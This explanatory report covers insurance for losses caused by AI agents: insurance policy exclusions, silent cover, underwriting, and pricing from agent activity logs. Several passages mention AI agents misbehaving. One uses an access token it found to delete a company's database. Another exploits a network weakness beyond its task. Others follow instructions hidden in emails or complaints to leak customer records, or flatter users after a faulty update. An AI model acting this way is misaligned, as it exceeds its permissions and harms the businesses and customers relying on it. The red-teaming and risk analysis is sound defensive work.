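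An assessor who works inside a developer can watch a risky test being prepared, ask why the model has internet access, and see the results the same day. A regulator that sends written questions may wait months for answers, as the AI Office's requests in October show. But an assessor whom the company hires and can replace has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Government assessors would avoid that conflict, though agencies may struggle to match AI companies' salaries. All assessors need the right to see internal models, direct contact with a regulator, and protection against dismissal for reporting bad news.

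Assessors will also see only what the developer controls. An assessor inside Anthropic could have examined how often Anthropic's model ignores safety instructions, but not the access token on a PocketOS computer that allowed one command to delete PocketOS's data.

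## What existing insurance policies cover and exclude

A company whose AI agent causes damage may not know whether its insurance covers the loss until it makes a claim. Insurers wrote most current policies with accidents, hackers and human error in mind, and they are changing the wording as policies come up for renewal.

### Reading a policy for agent losses

The insuring agreement describes what has to happen before the insurer owes anything, such as an accident that injures someone or a break-in to a computer system. If a loss doesn't fit that description, the policy doesn't cover it, even if no exclusion applies. The definitions come next, since a word like "property" may have a narrower meaning in the policy than in ordinary speech, followed by the exclusions and any exceptions to them, known as carve-backs. Endorsements can change all of these. In American courts, the policyholder generally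 has to prove that the loss fits the insuring agreement, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies.

Many losses caused by AI agents fall outside the insuring agreement. For example, general liability policies cover damage to tangible property, and the standard American definition leaves out electronic data, so the deletion of PocketOS's database would not have counted as property damage even under a policy with no AI exclusion.

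Which policy applies usually depends on what the victim alleges, not on the technology. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* calls this "classification risk". If a hiring agent discriminates, an applicant's lawsuit may fall under employment practices liability insurance, which covers claims by workers and job applicants. If the same agent leaks applications, the company would turn to its cyber policy. If investors sue because the company exaggerated what the agent could do, it would turn to its directors' and officers' policy. The insurer behind each policy may be narrowing its wording without regard to the others, so a loss can end up covered by none of them.

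An insurer may narrow coverage by changing a definition or moving AI losses out of the basic form, without adding a page that mentions AI in its title. A company should therefore compare each renewal with the expiring policy, including the form numbers and edition dates in small print.

General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen while the policy is in force, even if the victim sues years later. Cyber, professional liability and directors' policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, even over an earlier mistake. A new AI exclusion in a directors' policy can therefore remove cover for decisions the board has already made. A company that knows about a problem can often keep cover for it by reporting it to the insurer before renewal.

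### Silent cover and the lesson of cyber

Trout and colleagues think that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from silent cover, meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. They also report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, so the risk inside these policies was growing fast while insurers charged nothing for it. Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the insurer Chubb, told investors in October 2026 that AI liability was "not contemplated in casualty underwriting to date", according to *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (Hemenway, 2026).

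Some 20 years ago, insurers similarly discovered that their ordinary property and liability policies covered hacking and data breaches, which nobody had priced (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In 2017, the NotPetya malware disabled computers at the drug maker Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. The insurers relied on an exclusion for acts of war, since Western governments blamed Russia for the malware. Two New Jersey courts ruled against the insurers because the exclusion's wording concerned traditional warfare.

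Lloyd's of London ordered its insurers to make clear in every policy whether they covered cyber losses, starting with property damage policies in January 2020. Trout and colleagues suggest that Lloyd's or Britain's insurance supervisor set a similar deadline for insurers to clarify "silent" AI cover, where a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI losses.

The comparison with cyber has limits. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) argues that AI is harder to separate from other risks. An insurer can usually identify a hack as an event, whereas AI may have played some part in almost anything a company does. Companies that lost silent cyber cover could buy a cyber policy instead. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, contractors facing AI exclusions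 could not get replacement cover from an admitted (state-licensed) insurer.

### The three Verisk endorsements

Most American general liability insurers base their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional endorsements that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI.

CG 40 47, the broadest endorsement, applies to both halves of a general liability policy: Coverage A, for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B, for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and some violations of privacy and copyright. If a retailer's AI agent tells a customer that a cracked lamp is safe to use and the lamp burns down her house, CG 40 47 removes the retailer's cover for the fire. It also removes cover if the agent accuses a competitor of fraud.

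CG 40 48 removes only Coverage B, so the retailer would still be covered for the fire but not for the accusation. If the agent mainly writes to customers, Coverage B may be most of the cover that matters, because the agent is far more likely to make a false statement than to cause a fire.

CG 35 08 attaches to a separate policy for products and completed work, which covers harm caused by goods after they are sold or by a contractor's work after it is finished. The endorsement removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. If a builder's AI tool miscalculated the strength of a balcony and the balcony collapsed a year later, that policy would not cover the builder.

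General liability policies already didn't cover overpaid refunds or a deleted database, so none of the three takes away cover for them.

### Agents that act, and harm that "arises out of" AI

All three endorsements define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that has been trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. The Big "I", an association of American insurance agents, reproduces the definition in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

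An agent can do harm without publishing anything. Suppose it orders a replacement lamp with the wrong voltage, and the lamp starts a fire. The retailer would probably have a weak argument if it claimed that choosing a lamp isn't creating content. The definition depends on what a system can create, not on what it was doing when the harm occurred, and the agent's language model can write. The agent also places the order by producing a short piece of text or code.

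Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that a growing number of filings define generative AI in the policy and include autonomous agents in the definition. The retailer could argue that an insurer that wanted to exclude agents would have named them, as its competitors did.

The definition in the Verisk forms may be too narrow to include older kinds of AI. Lyons illustrates insurers' fears with a badly adjusted vision system that approves a whole run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. The forms might not exclude this loss, because a system that only sorts good parts from bad ones doesn't obviously create content, unless a court counts "good" or "bad" as a response.

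The reach of the exclusions also depends on the phrase "arising out of". Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, says courts interpret it broadly, requiring only a causal connection rather than a direct cause. Crawford worries that an overbroad exclusion could apply when an email program's AI suggests a reply containing a costly typo, even though people would normally blame the employee for not proofreading it. But the connection can't be too remote. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* notes that courts have upheld cover where the injury could have happened independently of the excluded conduct.

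Here is how CG 40 47 might apply to four fires. The answers are guesses, since they depend on the state and the facts.

| What happened before the fire | Does the harm arise out of generative AI? |
|---|---|
| The agent told the customer that her cracked lamp was safe | Almost certainly |
| The agent chose a replacement lamp with the wrong voltage | Probably, because its choice caused the fire |
| The agent sent the right lamp, which had a faulty switch from the factory | Probably not, though the insurer could argue that the agent put the lamp in her house |
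| An employee sent the faulty lamp, and a chatbot wrote the cover letter | No |

### Berkley's exclusion and directors' cover

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for directors' and officers', professional liability and fiduciary policies. It applies to any machine-based system that infers "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and counts predictions and decisions as outputs. This definition clearly includes agents and the vision system on the production line. Read literally, it also includes spam filters and credit scores, which companies have used for decades.

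The wording closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the EU adapted for its AI Act. Lawmakers limited the Act's main duties to specified uses, so a broad definition does less harm there than in Berkley's exclusion, which has no such limit.

The exclusion also applies to AI used "by any person or entity", so it includes a supplier's agent as well as the company's own. By contrast, *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion limited to generative AI used "by the insured", though it applies to claims "in any way involving" that use. Hamilton Insurance Group has used similar language and, according to Policyholder Pulse, names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. Product names in a policy can go out of date quickly, as Bard's did when Google renamed it in early 2024.

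Berkley's exclusion could harm directors the most. It removes cover for claims over the company's statements about AI, alleged violations of AI laws, and demands that the company investigate or monitor AI risks. An oversight claim over an agent alleges that directors failed to monitor it, so the exclusion would probably remove cover for the whole claim. Delaware law generally doesn't let a company reimburse its directors for settling a lawsuit brought on the company's behalf, so directors without insurance might have to pay the settlement themselves.

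Lyes explains in *Why AI is creating D&O risks no-one would have imagined* that directors' policies cover natural persons, and that board members remain legally responsible even when they relied on AI. Lyes works for CFC, an insurer that sells this cover, but the point follows from how the policies define an insured person.

### What state filings show

American insurers usually have to file new policy forms with state regulators, so outsiders can count the filings. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were already in force. The count covers 49 states and the District of Columbia and includes professional liability policies and umbrella policies, which pay above the limits of a company's other liability policies.

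The number of policies that contain an exclusion is still unknown. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the same 2,369 filing records, not a count of policies, despite its headline. One record could lead to thousands of exclusions or none. The Big "I" describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may use only for customers it considers risky. Filing records can also miss exclusions, because surplus lines insurers, which cover unusual risks, are generally exempt from filing their forms. Some of these insurers were using AI exclusions before ISO introduced its own.

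Regulators have rarely rejected AI exclusions. By April, they had approved about 41% and rejected fewer than 1%, according to Insuraviews, a company that analyzes filings. Many of the rest were presumably still pending. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an approval rate of over 80% for requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Regulators' reasons for rejecting exclusions included overly broad language, poor definitions and conflicts with state AI laws.

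Insurers began by adding AI exclusions to the upper layers of cover. About 40% of the exclusions in the Insuraviews data applied to umbrella and excess policies. A company could therefore have $2 million of cover for an AI agent's defamatory statement under its main policy and none under the policies above it.

Forecasts of how many insurers will adopt AI exclusions are mostly guesses. A founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover and benefits from exclusions, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusion endorsements at Verisk, told Carrier Management in July that he didn't know how many insurers were using them. In *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, the lawyer Darryl Smith expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication. Those renewals are spread over a full year, so a retailer that renewed on January 1, 2026, just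 as the forms became available, may not see one until January 1, 2027.

### Cyber policies when there is no intruder

Cyber insurers have mostly kept AI in their policies. Most policies require a security event, such as unauthorized access, but an AI agent can cause a loss without a hack. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of a company that authorizes an agent to enter its network and fix weaknesses. Without any hacker involved, the agent exploits one of those weaknesses, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data.

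Whether a policy covers a loss caused by an AI agent may depend on how the loss happened. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and the agent sends out customer records, the company has a good argument that an outsider breached its security. PocketOS's case is harder because an insurer could argue that the agent's command was authorized, since Railway's system treated it as authorized, while PocketOS could reply that nobody had authorized the agent to use the access token it found. If an agent with permission to pay refunds pays the wrong ones, that is probably not a security event.

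QBE, Beazley and MSIG are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording. QBE says its policy still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. This reassures companies worried about AI-driven attacks, but it doesn't settle whether losses are covered when an agent's mistake causes no such incident. Some insurers may classify a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event. Insurers are also discussing excluding losses that a single model causes at many companies.

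The phrase "acting as designed" could cause many disputes. The retailer's agent was designed to decide refunds by itself, but not to overpay customers. A clearer policy would specify whether it covers an agent that exceeds its permissions and whether it covers one that uses them badly. The company's list of what the agent may access and spend would then help settle a claim.

### Why some British insurers write cover in

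Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some British insurers were adding explicit AI cover across major business policies, while American insurers still focused on exclusions. CFC (2026) announced explicit AI wording in seven of its policies so that customers would not have to rely on silent cover. CIR Magazine's *Hiscox adds AI risk protection to tech PI product* reported that Hiscox UK had added explicit AI wording to its professional liability policy for technology companies, including cover for model development and advice to clients.

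Customer demand is one reason. Insurance Day's *How insurers are grappling with silent AI* describes brokers and policyholders pressing for explicit cover, although some insurers want broad exclusions. The Lloyd's deadline for cyber probably helped too, by giving insurers practice in stating their position. In the United States, the ISO system lets many insurers adopt the same exclusion quickly, and large jury awards make open-ended cover riskier for them.

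The British and American examples differ partly because they involve different types of policy. The British examples include professional liability insurance for technology companies, which buy it because their software might fail. The American exclusions are mostly in general liability policies and the layers of cover above them. Most cyber insurers are clarifying their cover rather than excluding AI.

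Explicit AI wording can reduce cover. If an endorsement lists five AI risks, an insurer may argue that a sixth isn't covered, while an older policy that didn't mention AI might have paid. Insurance Business' *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* reports that some insurers deliberately avoid naming individual AI risks. Explicit AI cover is also largely untested. A Hiscox manager told Insurance Times that the company had not yet seen a claim under its technology AI cover.

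### One weekend, three losses

Suppose the retailer's refund agent receives its faulty update on Friday evening, with no attacker involved, and runs until Monday morning. It overpays customers by $576,000. On Saturday it answers a corporate client's question by attaching a file with the names, addresses and orders of 20,000 other customers, and the leak costs the retailer $400,000 in legal advice, notices and compensation. On Sunday it tells several customers that a named courier firm steals parcels. The firm sues, and the lawsuit costs the retailer $500,000 to defend and settle.

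| Loss | Policy that might answer | Term that might defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid refunds, $576,000 | Crime or cyber | No theft by an employee, no security event, and money the retailer paid willingly |
| Leaked data, $400,000 | Cyber | A requirement of unauthorized access, or an exclusion for agents acting as designed |
| Defamation, $500,000 | General liability, Coverage B | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 |

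The retailer will probably bear the refunds itself. Its liability policies won't help, because customers who received too much money have nothing to sue over. Crime policies cover theft by employees and some kinds of fraud, but the agent is not an employee and its overpayments were not theft or fraud. Where a customer lied, the insurer can argue that the retailer chose to pay, and policies that cover such deception often cap the payout at a small amount. Some cyber policies pay for income lost when a system fails, but the retailer's system kept running.

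The data leak is more likely to be covered. Many cyber policies cover the accidental disclosure of personal data, whether or not anyone broke in. If the policy covers only security failures, the insurer can argue that there wasn't one, because the agent had permission to read the records and send email. The retailer could also try its general liability policy, since Coverage B includes some privacy violations. But insurers have had a standard exclusion for data breaches since 2014, and CG 40 47 would be another obstacle.

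The Verisk endorsements matter most for defamation claims. Without one, Coverage B would probably pay, because it covers written statements that defame a business. If the policy includes CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, the insurer would almost certainly refuse. The cyber policy is a poor substitute because, as Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* explains, a chatbot that invents a fact has usually caused neither a security incident nor a data breach. The retailer would need a policy with a media liability section, which covers harm from published content.

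General liability policies also exclude statements the policyholder knew were false. Nobody at the retailer knew on Sunday what the agent was writing. But if a manager reads the courier's complaint on Monday and leaves the agent running, the insurer could use this exclusion to deny coverage for later messages.

If the cyber insurer pays for the leak after a $100,000 deductible and the general liability insurer pays for the lawsuit in full, the retailer bears $676,000 of its $1,476,000 loss, or almost half. Adding CG 40 47 raises the retailer's share to $1,176,000, or about 80%. Stopping the agent 15 minutes after the update would have limited the loss to $2,400 and prevented the leak and the lawsuit.

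If shareholders then sued the directors over what happened that weekend, the directors' policy might pay for their defense, unless it contained an exclusion like Berkley's. The AI supplier's contract is unlikely to cover losses that insurance doesn't, since most AI vendors cap their liability at a small sum.

### The case for excluding AI, and the case against

Insurers' best argument is accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of a $500,000 defamation claim caused by its agent. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $5 million. If the claims are independent, it will see more than 20 in a year only about once in 600 years. But if one faulty model update causes a claim at 5% of the companies, the insurer faces 500 claims totaling $250 million.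 This isn't a remote risk, since three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims involving generative AI were likely to increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Lam of Verisk argues that if underwriters can't exclude AI, they might refuse to insure some companies at all. A company that uses little AI would be much better off with a policy that excludes it than with no policy.

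The broker Marsh makes the main case against broad AI exclusions. In Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Nick Studer, who heads its risk business, says it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of many losses. If an employee uses AI to plan a delivery route and the driver hits a cyclist, the victim's injury and the driver's carelessness are the same as they would be without AI. The insurer has charged for that risk for years, and an exclusion would let it keep the premium without covering the accident. The objection is sound, although Marsh works for companies that buy insurance.

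The evidence on AI losses so far is mixed. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, describes "very limited claim activity". Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) cites a survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their policyholders had already had losses linked to AI. Both can be true, since some losses may be too small to claim for and "linked to AI" could be interpreted very broadly.

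Accumulation risk justifies a narrower exclusion than the ones insurers have written. An insurer could exclude losses that one model's failure causes at many companies and still cover an isolated mistake. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures at model providers for now, because insurers can't yet handle so many claims at once. Under that exclusion, the retailer would not be covered for losses from its Friday update if the update had come from the model's provider, but it would still be covered for mistakes that began with its own instructions or settings.

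No court appears to have interpreted the new exclusions yet. In July, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that there was still no leading case and suggested that the first ones might involve directors' and professional liability policies. Policyholders will rely on older rules, under which courts interpret exclusions narrowly and sometimes refuse to apply one that would "swallow" the cover a policy promises. A liability insurer also generally has to defend a whole lawsuit if even one allegation in it might be covered. The retailer could benefit from this rule if the courier firm also sued over something an employee had said by phone.

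A company whose whole business runs on agents could argue that an absolute AI exclusion removes much of the cover its policy promises. A similar argument succeeded against an older exclusion in 2023. People had sued Wynndalco, a technology company, over its part in selling Clearview AI's face recognition software to the Chicago police. Its insurer relied on an exclusion for violations of laws about collecting or distributing information. A federal appeals court found that a literal reading would remove much of the cover the policy promised for publishing harms, and required the insurer to defend Wynndalco. Later that year, an Illinois appeals court disagreed with this reasoning in another case, so a company challenging an AI exclusion this way can't count on winning.

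Policyholders' lawyers also argue that older policies covered AI, because insurers would otherwise have had no reason to add the new exclusions. Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument, though an insurer can reply that it was only clarifying its position. The argument may help a company whose AI agent caused an injury in 2025, before its general liability policy contained an exclusion.

A company has more control over the wording before it signs. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) suggests asking insurers to delete phrases such as "arising out of", define what counts as "use", and add exceptions for incidental use and ordinary negligence. Insurance Insider reports that a softening market, with falling premiums and more competition for customers, is making insurers reluctant to exclude AI. This should help buyers negotiate. The Insuraviews analysts expect some insurers to offer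 exceptions for AI use that a company discloses and can audit, so keeping a good inventory of its agents may help a company keep its cover.

The company also has to be accurate in what it tells the insurer. If the retailer writes in its application that employees monitor the agent day and night, but the logs show that nobody was watching that weekend, the insurer may be able to refuse the claims even if the policy has no AI exclusion.

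## Underwriting and pricing cover for agents

An insurer that explicitly covers an AI agent has to decide what to charge. For most risks, underwriters start from past claims. If 2% of similar warehouses burned down last year, about 2% will probably burn down next year. Past claims are a poor guide to losses from agents because next year's agents will differ from last year's.

### Why past claims are a poor guide

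A claim can take a year or more to affect prices, because somebody has to notice the harm, the parties have to settle, and the insurer has to record the result. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing an agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for a car. By the time an insurer has a good set of claims, those claims may involve agents that its policyholders have already replaced.

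One policyholder's record is even less informative. If the large retailer's refund agent gets a faulty update once every two years on average, it has a 61% chance of getting through its first year without one. If it gets one every five years, the chance is 82%. An underwriter who sees one year without a faulty update can hardly tell the two rates apart, although the agent should cost two and a half times as much to insure at the higher rate.

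If the insurer charges everyone the average price, careful companies will find the cover too expensive and won't buy it. The insurer is then left with the careless ones and has to raise the price, a problem known as adverse selection.

Insurers have priced cover for new technology before, with few past claims to go on. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran. Trout and colleagues note that this was roughly right, while a government report from the same period put the chance at one in 20,000. The insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants. Reactors change little from year to year, so the engineers' findings stayed accurate for months, but underwriters of agents would have to inspect far more often because agents change faster.

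### Testing and auditing the agent

Trout and colleagues divide the work of insuring agents into eight components. The last column applies their proposals to the refund agent. Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells cover for agents.

| Component | What insurers would do | What it could mean for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Pool records of failures and near misses | Report a faulty update even if the loss is below the deductible |
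| Accumulation research | Model events that hit many policyholders at once | Tell the insurer which model and version the agent uses |
| Standards | Reward companies that pass a detailed audit | Show auditors the agent's permissions, logs and test results |
| Contract design | Agree on definitions, exclusions and what counts as one loss | Know in advance how the insurer will count thousands of wrong refunds |
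| Risk selection | Test the agent and question the people who run it | Let testers try to trick the agent into paying false claims |
| Pricing | Combine test results, usage and safeguards | Pay according to how many refunds the agent handles |
| Monitoring | Repeat tests and check safeguards during the year | Rerun the tests whenever the model changes |
| Claims handling | Help contain a failure, then establish its cause | Call a specialist team that can restore a working version |

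An underwriter can learn a lot about an agent before testing it by checking it against the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three dangerous abilities: processing material from outsiders, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The refund agent has all three because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, and pays out money. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a complaint that make the agent find customer records and send them out. The underwriter might require a separate program to approve every outgoing message that contains personal data.

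The tests then estimate how often the agent fails and how badly. Performance evaluations give it realistic tasks and count its mistakes. Red teaming, in which testers attack the agent, shows how much damage a determined person could make it do. In chaos testing, testers deliberately break part of the system. For example, they could have the delivery agent report that 1,000 parcels are lost and see whether the refund agent pays for them all.

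An underwriter can't learn from tests of today's agent how often future updates will go wrong, and the price depends heavily on that. But the insurer can reduce the problem by requiring the retailer to run its 600 test claims before accepting each update, and every night in case the provider changes the model without notice. A version that gets 20% of refunds wrong would fail about 120 of the 600 claims.

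Audits against a shared standard could save each insurer from designing its own tests. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks, which differ greatly in detail. Under ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, companies must define how they will check their systems, but the standard doesn't mention hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent. The risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends ways to reduce hallucinations. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, concentrates on cybersecurity. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards against hallucinations, requires agents to pass outside tests, and changes every quarter. ISO typically revises its standards about every five years, and the length of tasks agents can complete could double 15 times in that period.

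AIUC-1 looks the most useful of the four for an underwriter, but AIUC wrote it. Trout and colleagues disclose this conflict and list the standard's disadvantages, including its burden on companies. Fortune (2025) describes AIUC's plan to sell standards, audits and insurance together, with prices that reflect how safe each agent is. A company that earns money from certifying agents has a reason to pass them, as credit rating agencies had a reason to overrate the borrowers who paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC can reply that it will lose money if certified agents fail, but the strength of that reply depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays itself and how much it passes to other insurers.

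Certification can also hurt the policyholder, because an insurer may refuse a claim if the company let its certificate lapse. A retailer that passes the audit in January and connects a new payment tool in February should tell its insurer.

### What cover for the refund agent would cost

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and the amount of use. The insurer then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and accumulation risk, and adds a margin. Leaving out the adjustments gives a simple version:

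*premium = expected claims per year ÷ share of the premium that pays claims*

If the retailer takes 60 hours to find a faulty update to the refund agent, the fault costs $576,000. With a $50,000 deductible, the insurer pays $526,000 of that. At one such fault every two years, the expected claims are $263,000 a year. If the insurer wants claims to use 60% of the premium, leaving the rest for expenses and profit, it has to charge about $438,000 a year.

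| Time until the retailer stops the agent | Loss | Insurer pays | Expected claims per year | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | $576,000 | $526,000 | $263,000 | $438,000 |
| 24 hours | $230,400 | $180,400 | $90,200 | $150,000 |
| 12 hours | $115,200 | $65,200 | $32,600 | $54,000 |
| 4 hours | $38,400 | $0 | $0 | $0 for this fault |

If the retailer stops the agent after 12 hours instead of 60, the premium falls by a factor of eight rather than five, because the deductible absorbs a larger share of a smaller loss. If the retailer stops the agent within four hours, the loss does not reach the deductible.

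Few insurers would give such a large discount for a safeguard. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% for excellent security, according to Trout and colleagues, and nuclear insurers have offered up to about 40%. A 25% discount would leave the retailer paying $329,000 for a risk that good monitoring had almost eliminated. An insurer that watched the retailer stop the agent in a drill, then based the premium directly on detection time, could charge much less and still make money.

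Without insurance, faulty updates cost the retailer an average of $288,000 a year. With insurance, it pays $463,000 a year, which covers the premium and an average of $25,000 in deductibles. A reviewer on duty day and night would cost about $263,000 a year and would probably catch the fault in the first hour or two. The retailer should therefore hire reviewers before it buys cover for overpaid refunds. Insurance makes more sense for losses that reviewers can't prevent and the retailer can't comfortably afford, such as a large lawsuit.

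The premium also depends on a guess about how often updates fail. It would be $877,000 at one fault a year and $175,000 at one every five years. Usage matters too. The agent handles about 5.3 million refunds a year, so the $438,000 premium comes to about eight cents a refund. If the number of refunds doubles in June, a flat annual premium will be far too low by December. Trout and colleagues suggest charging by usage, much as some car insurers charge by the mile. Model providers could supply the usage figures, along with which model version a company runs and whether it has switched off any safety filters.

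The agent's routine errors don't belong in the policy. In normal operation it makes $240 of errors an hour, or about $2.1 million a year. An insurer would have to charge about $3.5 million to cover them, so the retailer would pay about $1.4 million more than it got back.

The contract also has to define what counts as a single loss. During the 60-hour fault, the agent pays 7,200 wrong refunds of $80 each. If each refund is a separate loss, each falls below the deductible and the insurer owes nothing. If together they are one loss, the insurer owes $526,000. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. A policy for agents could avoid this dispute by stating that all errors from one update are a single loss.

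### Pricing from activity logs

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed method that prices each task from a log of the agent's steps. The method treats the customer, the task and the log together as the thing to insure, because the same command can be harmless in a test system and ruinous at a bank.

Their method scores each step for how hard it would be to undo, from zero for reading a file to one for deleting it permanently. It multiplies this by a weighted sum of four other scores: how much the step could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when the step came, and how clearly a log would show that the agent caused the loss. The task's overall score is 60% the average step and 40% the average of the riskiest steps, so one dangerous action can outweigh many safe ones. A formula turns the score into a probability of loss. The expected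 claim is then:

*expected claim = probability of loss × share attributable to the agent × insurer's share × average payout after the deductible, up to the limit*

In one example, an agent fixes a program that reads dates and then changes a customer's live database. Eight of its ten steps only read files or run checks. Nearly all the risk comes from the database change, which the agent makes without a trial run. The method estimates a 22% chance of failure and an expected loss of $6,453, and sets a premium of $12,324. No company would pay that much to insure one task, since it is more than 40% of the $29,200 at stake. It makes more sense to pause the agent and do a trial run. The method can trigger such pauses when they cost less than the claims they are likely to prevent.

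Xu and colleagues tested this on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 logs from real coding agents. In the simulation, a single price for all customers differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 a task, and pricing from the logs reduced that error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task and would have had good reason to leave.

Reviewing the riskiest tasks prevented losses, which better pricing did not. On the real logs, reviewing 19% of tasks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved about the same reduction but reviewed 51% of tasks. Stopping every task in which the agent used a dangerous tool affected 26% of tasks and reduced losses less.

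The pricing result is weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues generated the simulated logs from each task's true chance of failure, plus a little random noise, so most of the information needed to predict failure was already in the logs. Real logs were much less informative. A real task that failed received a higher risk score than one that succeeded only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The dollar losses for the real tasks also came from the researchers' own rules, because no insurer has published enough claims involving AI agents. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but the labels were already filled in, and people tend to agree with labels they are shown. Xu and colleagues warn against using the figures as final insurance rates.

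The finding about review is more useful because a company can already use its logs to choose which tasks people check, even if nobody can yet turn those logs into a reliable premium. Xu and colleagues also argue that insurers should cover only agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, since an insurer needs many comparable tasks to learn from. The refund agent would qualify, but an office assistant that does tasks as different as writing emails and ranking job applicants would not.

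### When 200 companies share one model

Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies like the retailer. It collects about $88 million a year and expects to pay $53 million in claims. If faults occur independently at each company, the insurer will receive about 100 claims a year, and in 19 years out of 20 it will pay roughly $42 million to $63 million.

Suppose all 200 agents run on the same model, and the faulty updates come from its provider. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $53 million a year. But in about 61% of years it pays nothing, and in 30% it pays for one event that costs $105 million, more than all the premiums it collected that year. In the remaining 9% it faces at least two such events. Adding another 200 policyholders on the same model would double both the premiums and the loss. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that losses from separate mistakes average out as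 an insurer grows, while losses from a shared failure do not.

Faster detection helps here too. If all 200 companies stopped their agents within four hours, they would lose $7.7 million in total and the insurer would pay nothing. This assumes that their monitoring doesn't depend on the model that failed.

Many companies share a model provider. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models for more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users too much, and withdrew it about a week later. A fault that overpaid refunds for a week would cost the retailer $1.6 million.

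Trout and colleagues point out that providers offer several models with different weaknesses, and that most developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup is very useful when a model goes offline, but much less so when the model keeps running and makes plausible mistakes, because developers won't switch until someone notices the mistakes.

Insurers currently protect themselves with low limits and exclusions for failures at model providers. The exclusion would be hard to apply to the retailer's claim because the insurer would have to show that the provider's update caused the errors. It might do this by running the same complaints through the model without the retailer's own instructions. If the retailer kept poor logs, the two sides could argue about the cause for years.

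A $105 million event would hurt one insurer, but reinsurers could absorb it. A shared failure would have to hit about 95,000 companies like the retailer to cost insurers $50 billion. Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover above that amount. They have in mind much worse events, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an AI-enabled biological attack, and discuss three ways to pay for them.

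Catastrophe bonds are one way to bring in capital from outside the insurance industry. Investors put money in a trust and receive a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. This capital is expensive, though, and the bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors would also know much less than AI companies about what might go wrong.

The leading AI developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Nuclear plant operators did this, and their mutual supports inspections by other operators and charges safer plants less. Each developer would have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their disasters. But the nuclear mutual's members don't compete the way AI developers do, and developers may refuse to show rivals their unreleased models. A mutual with only a few members also spreads risk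 poorly.

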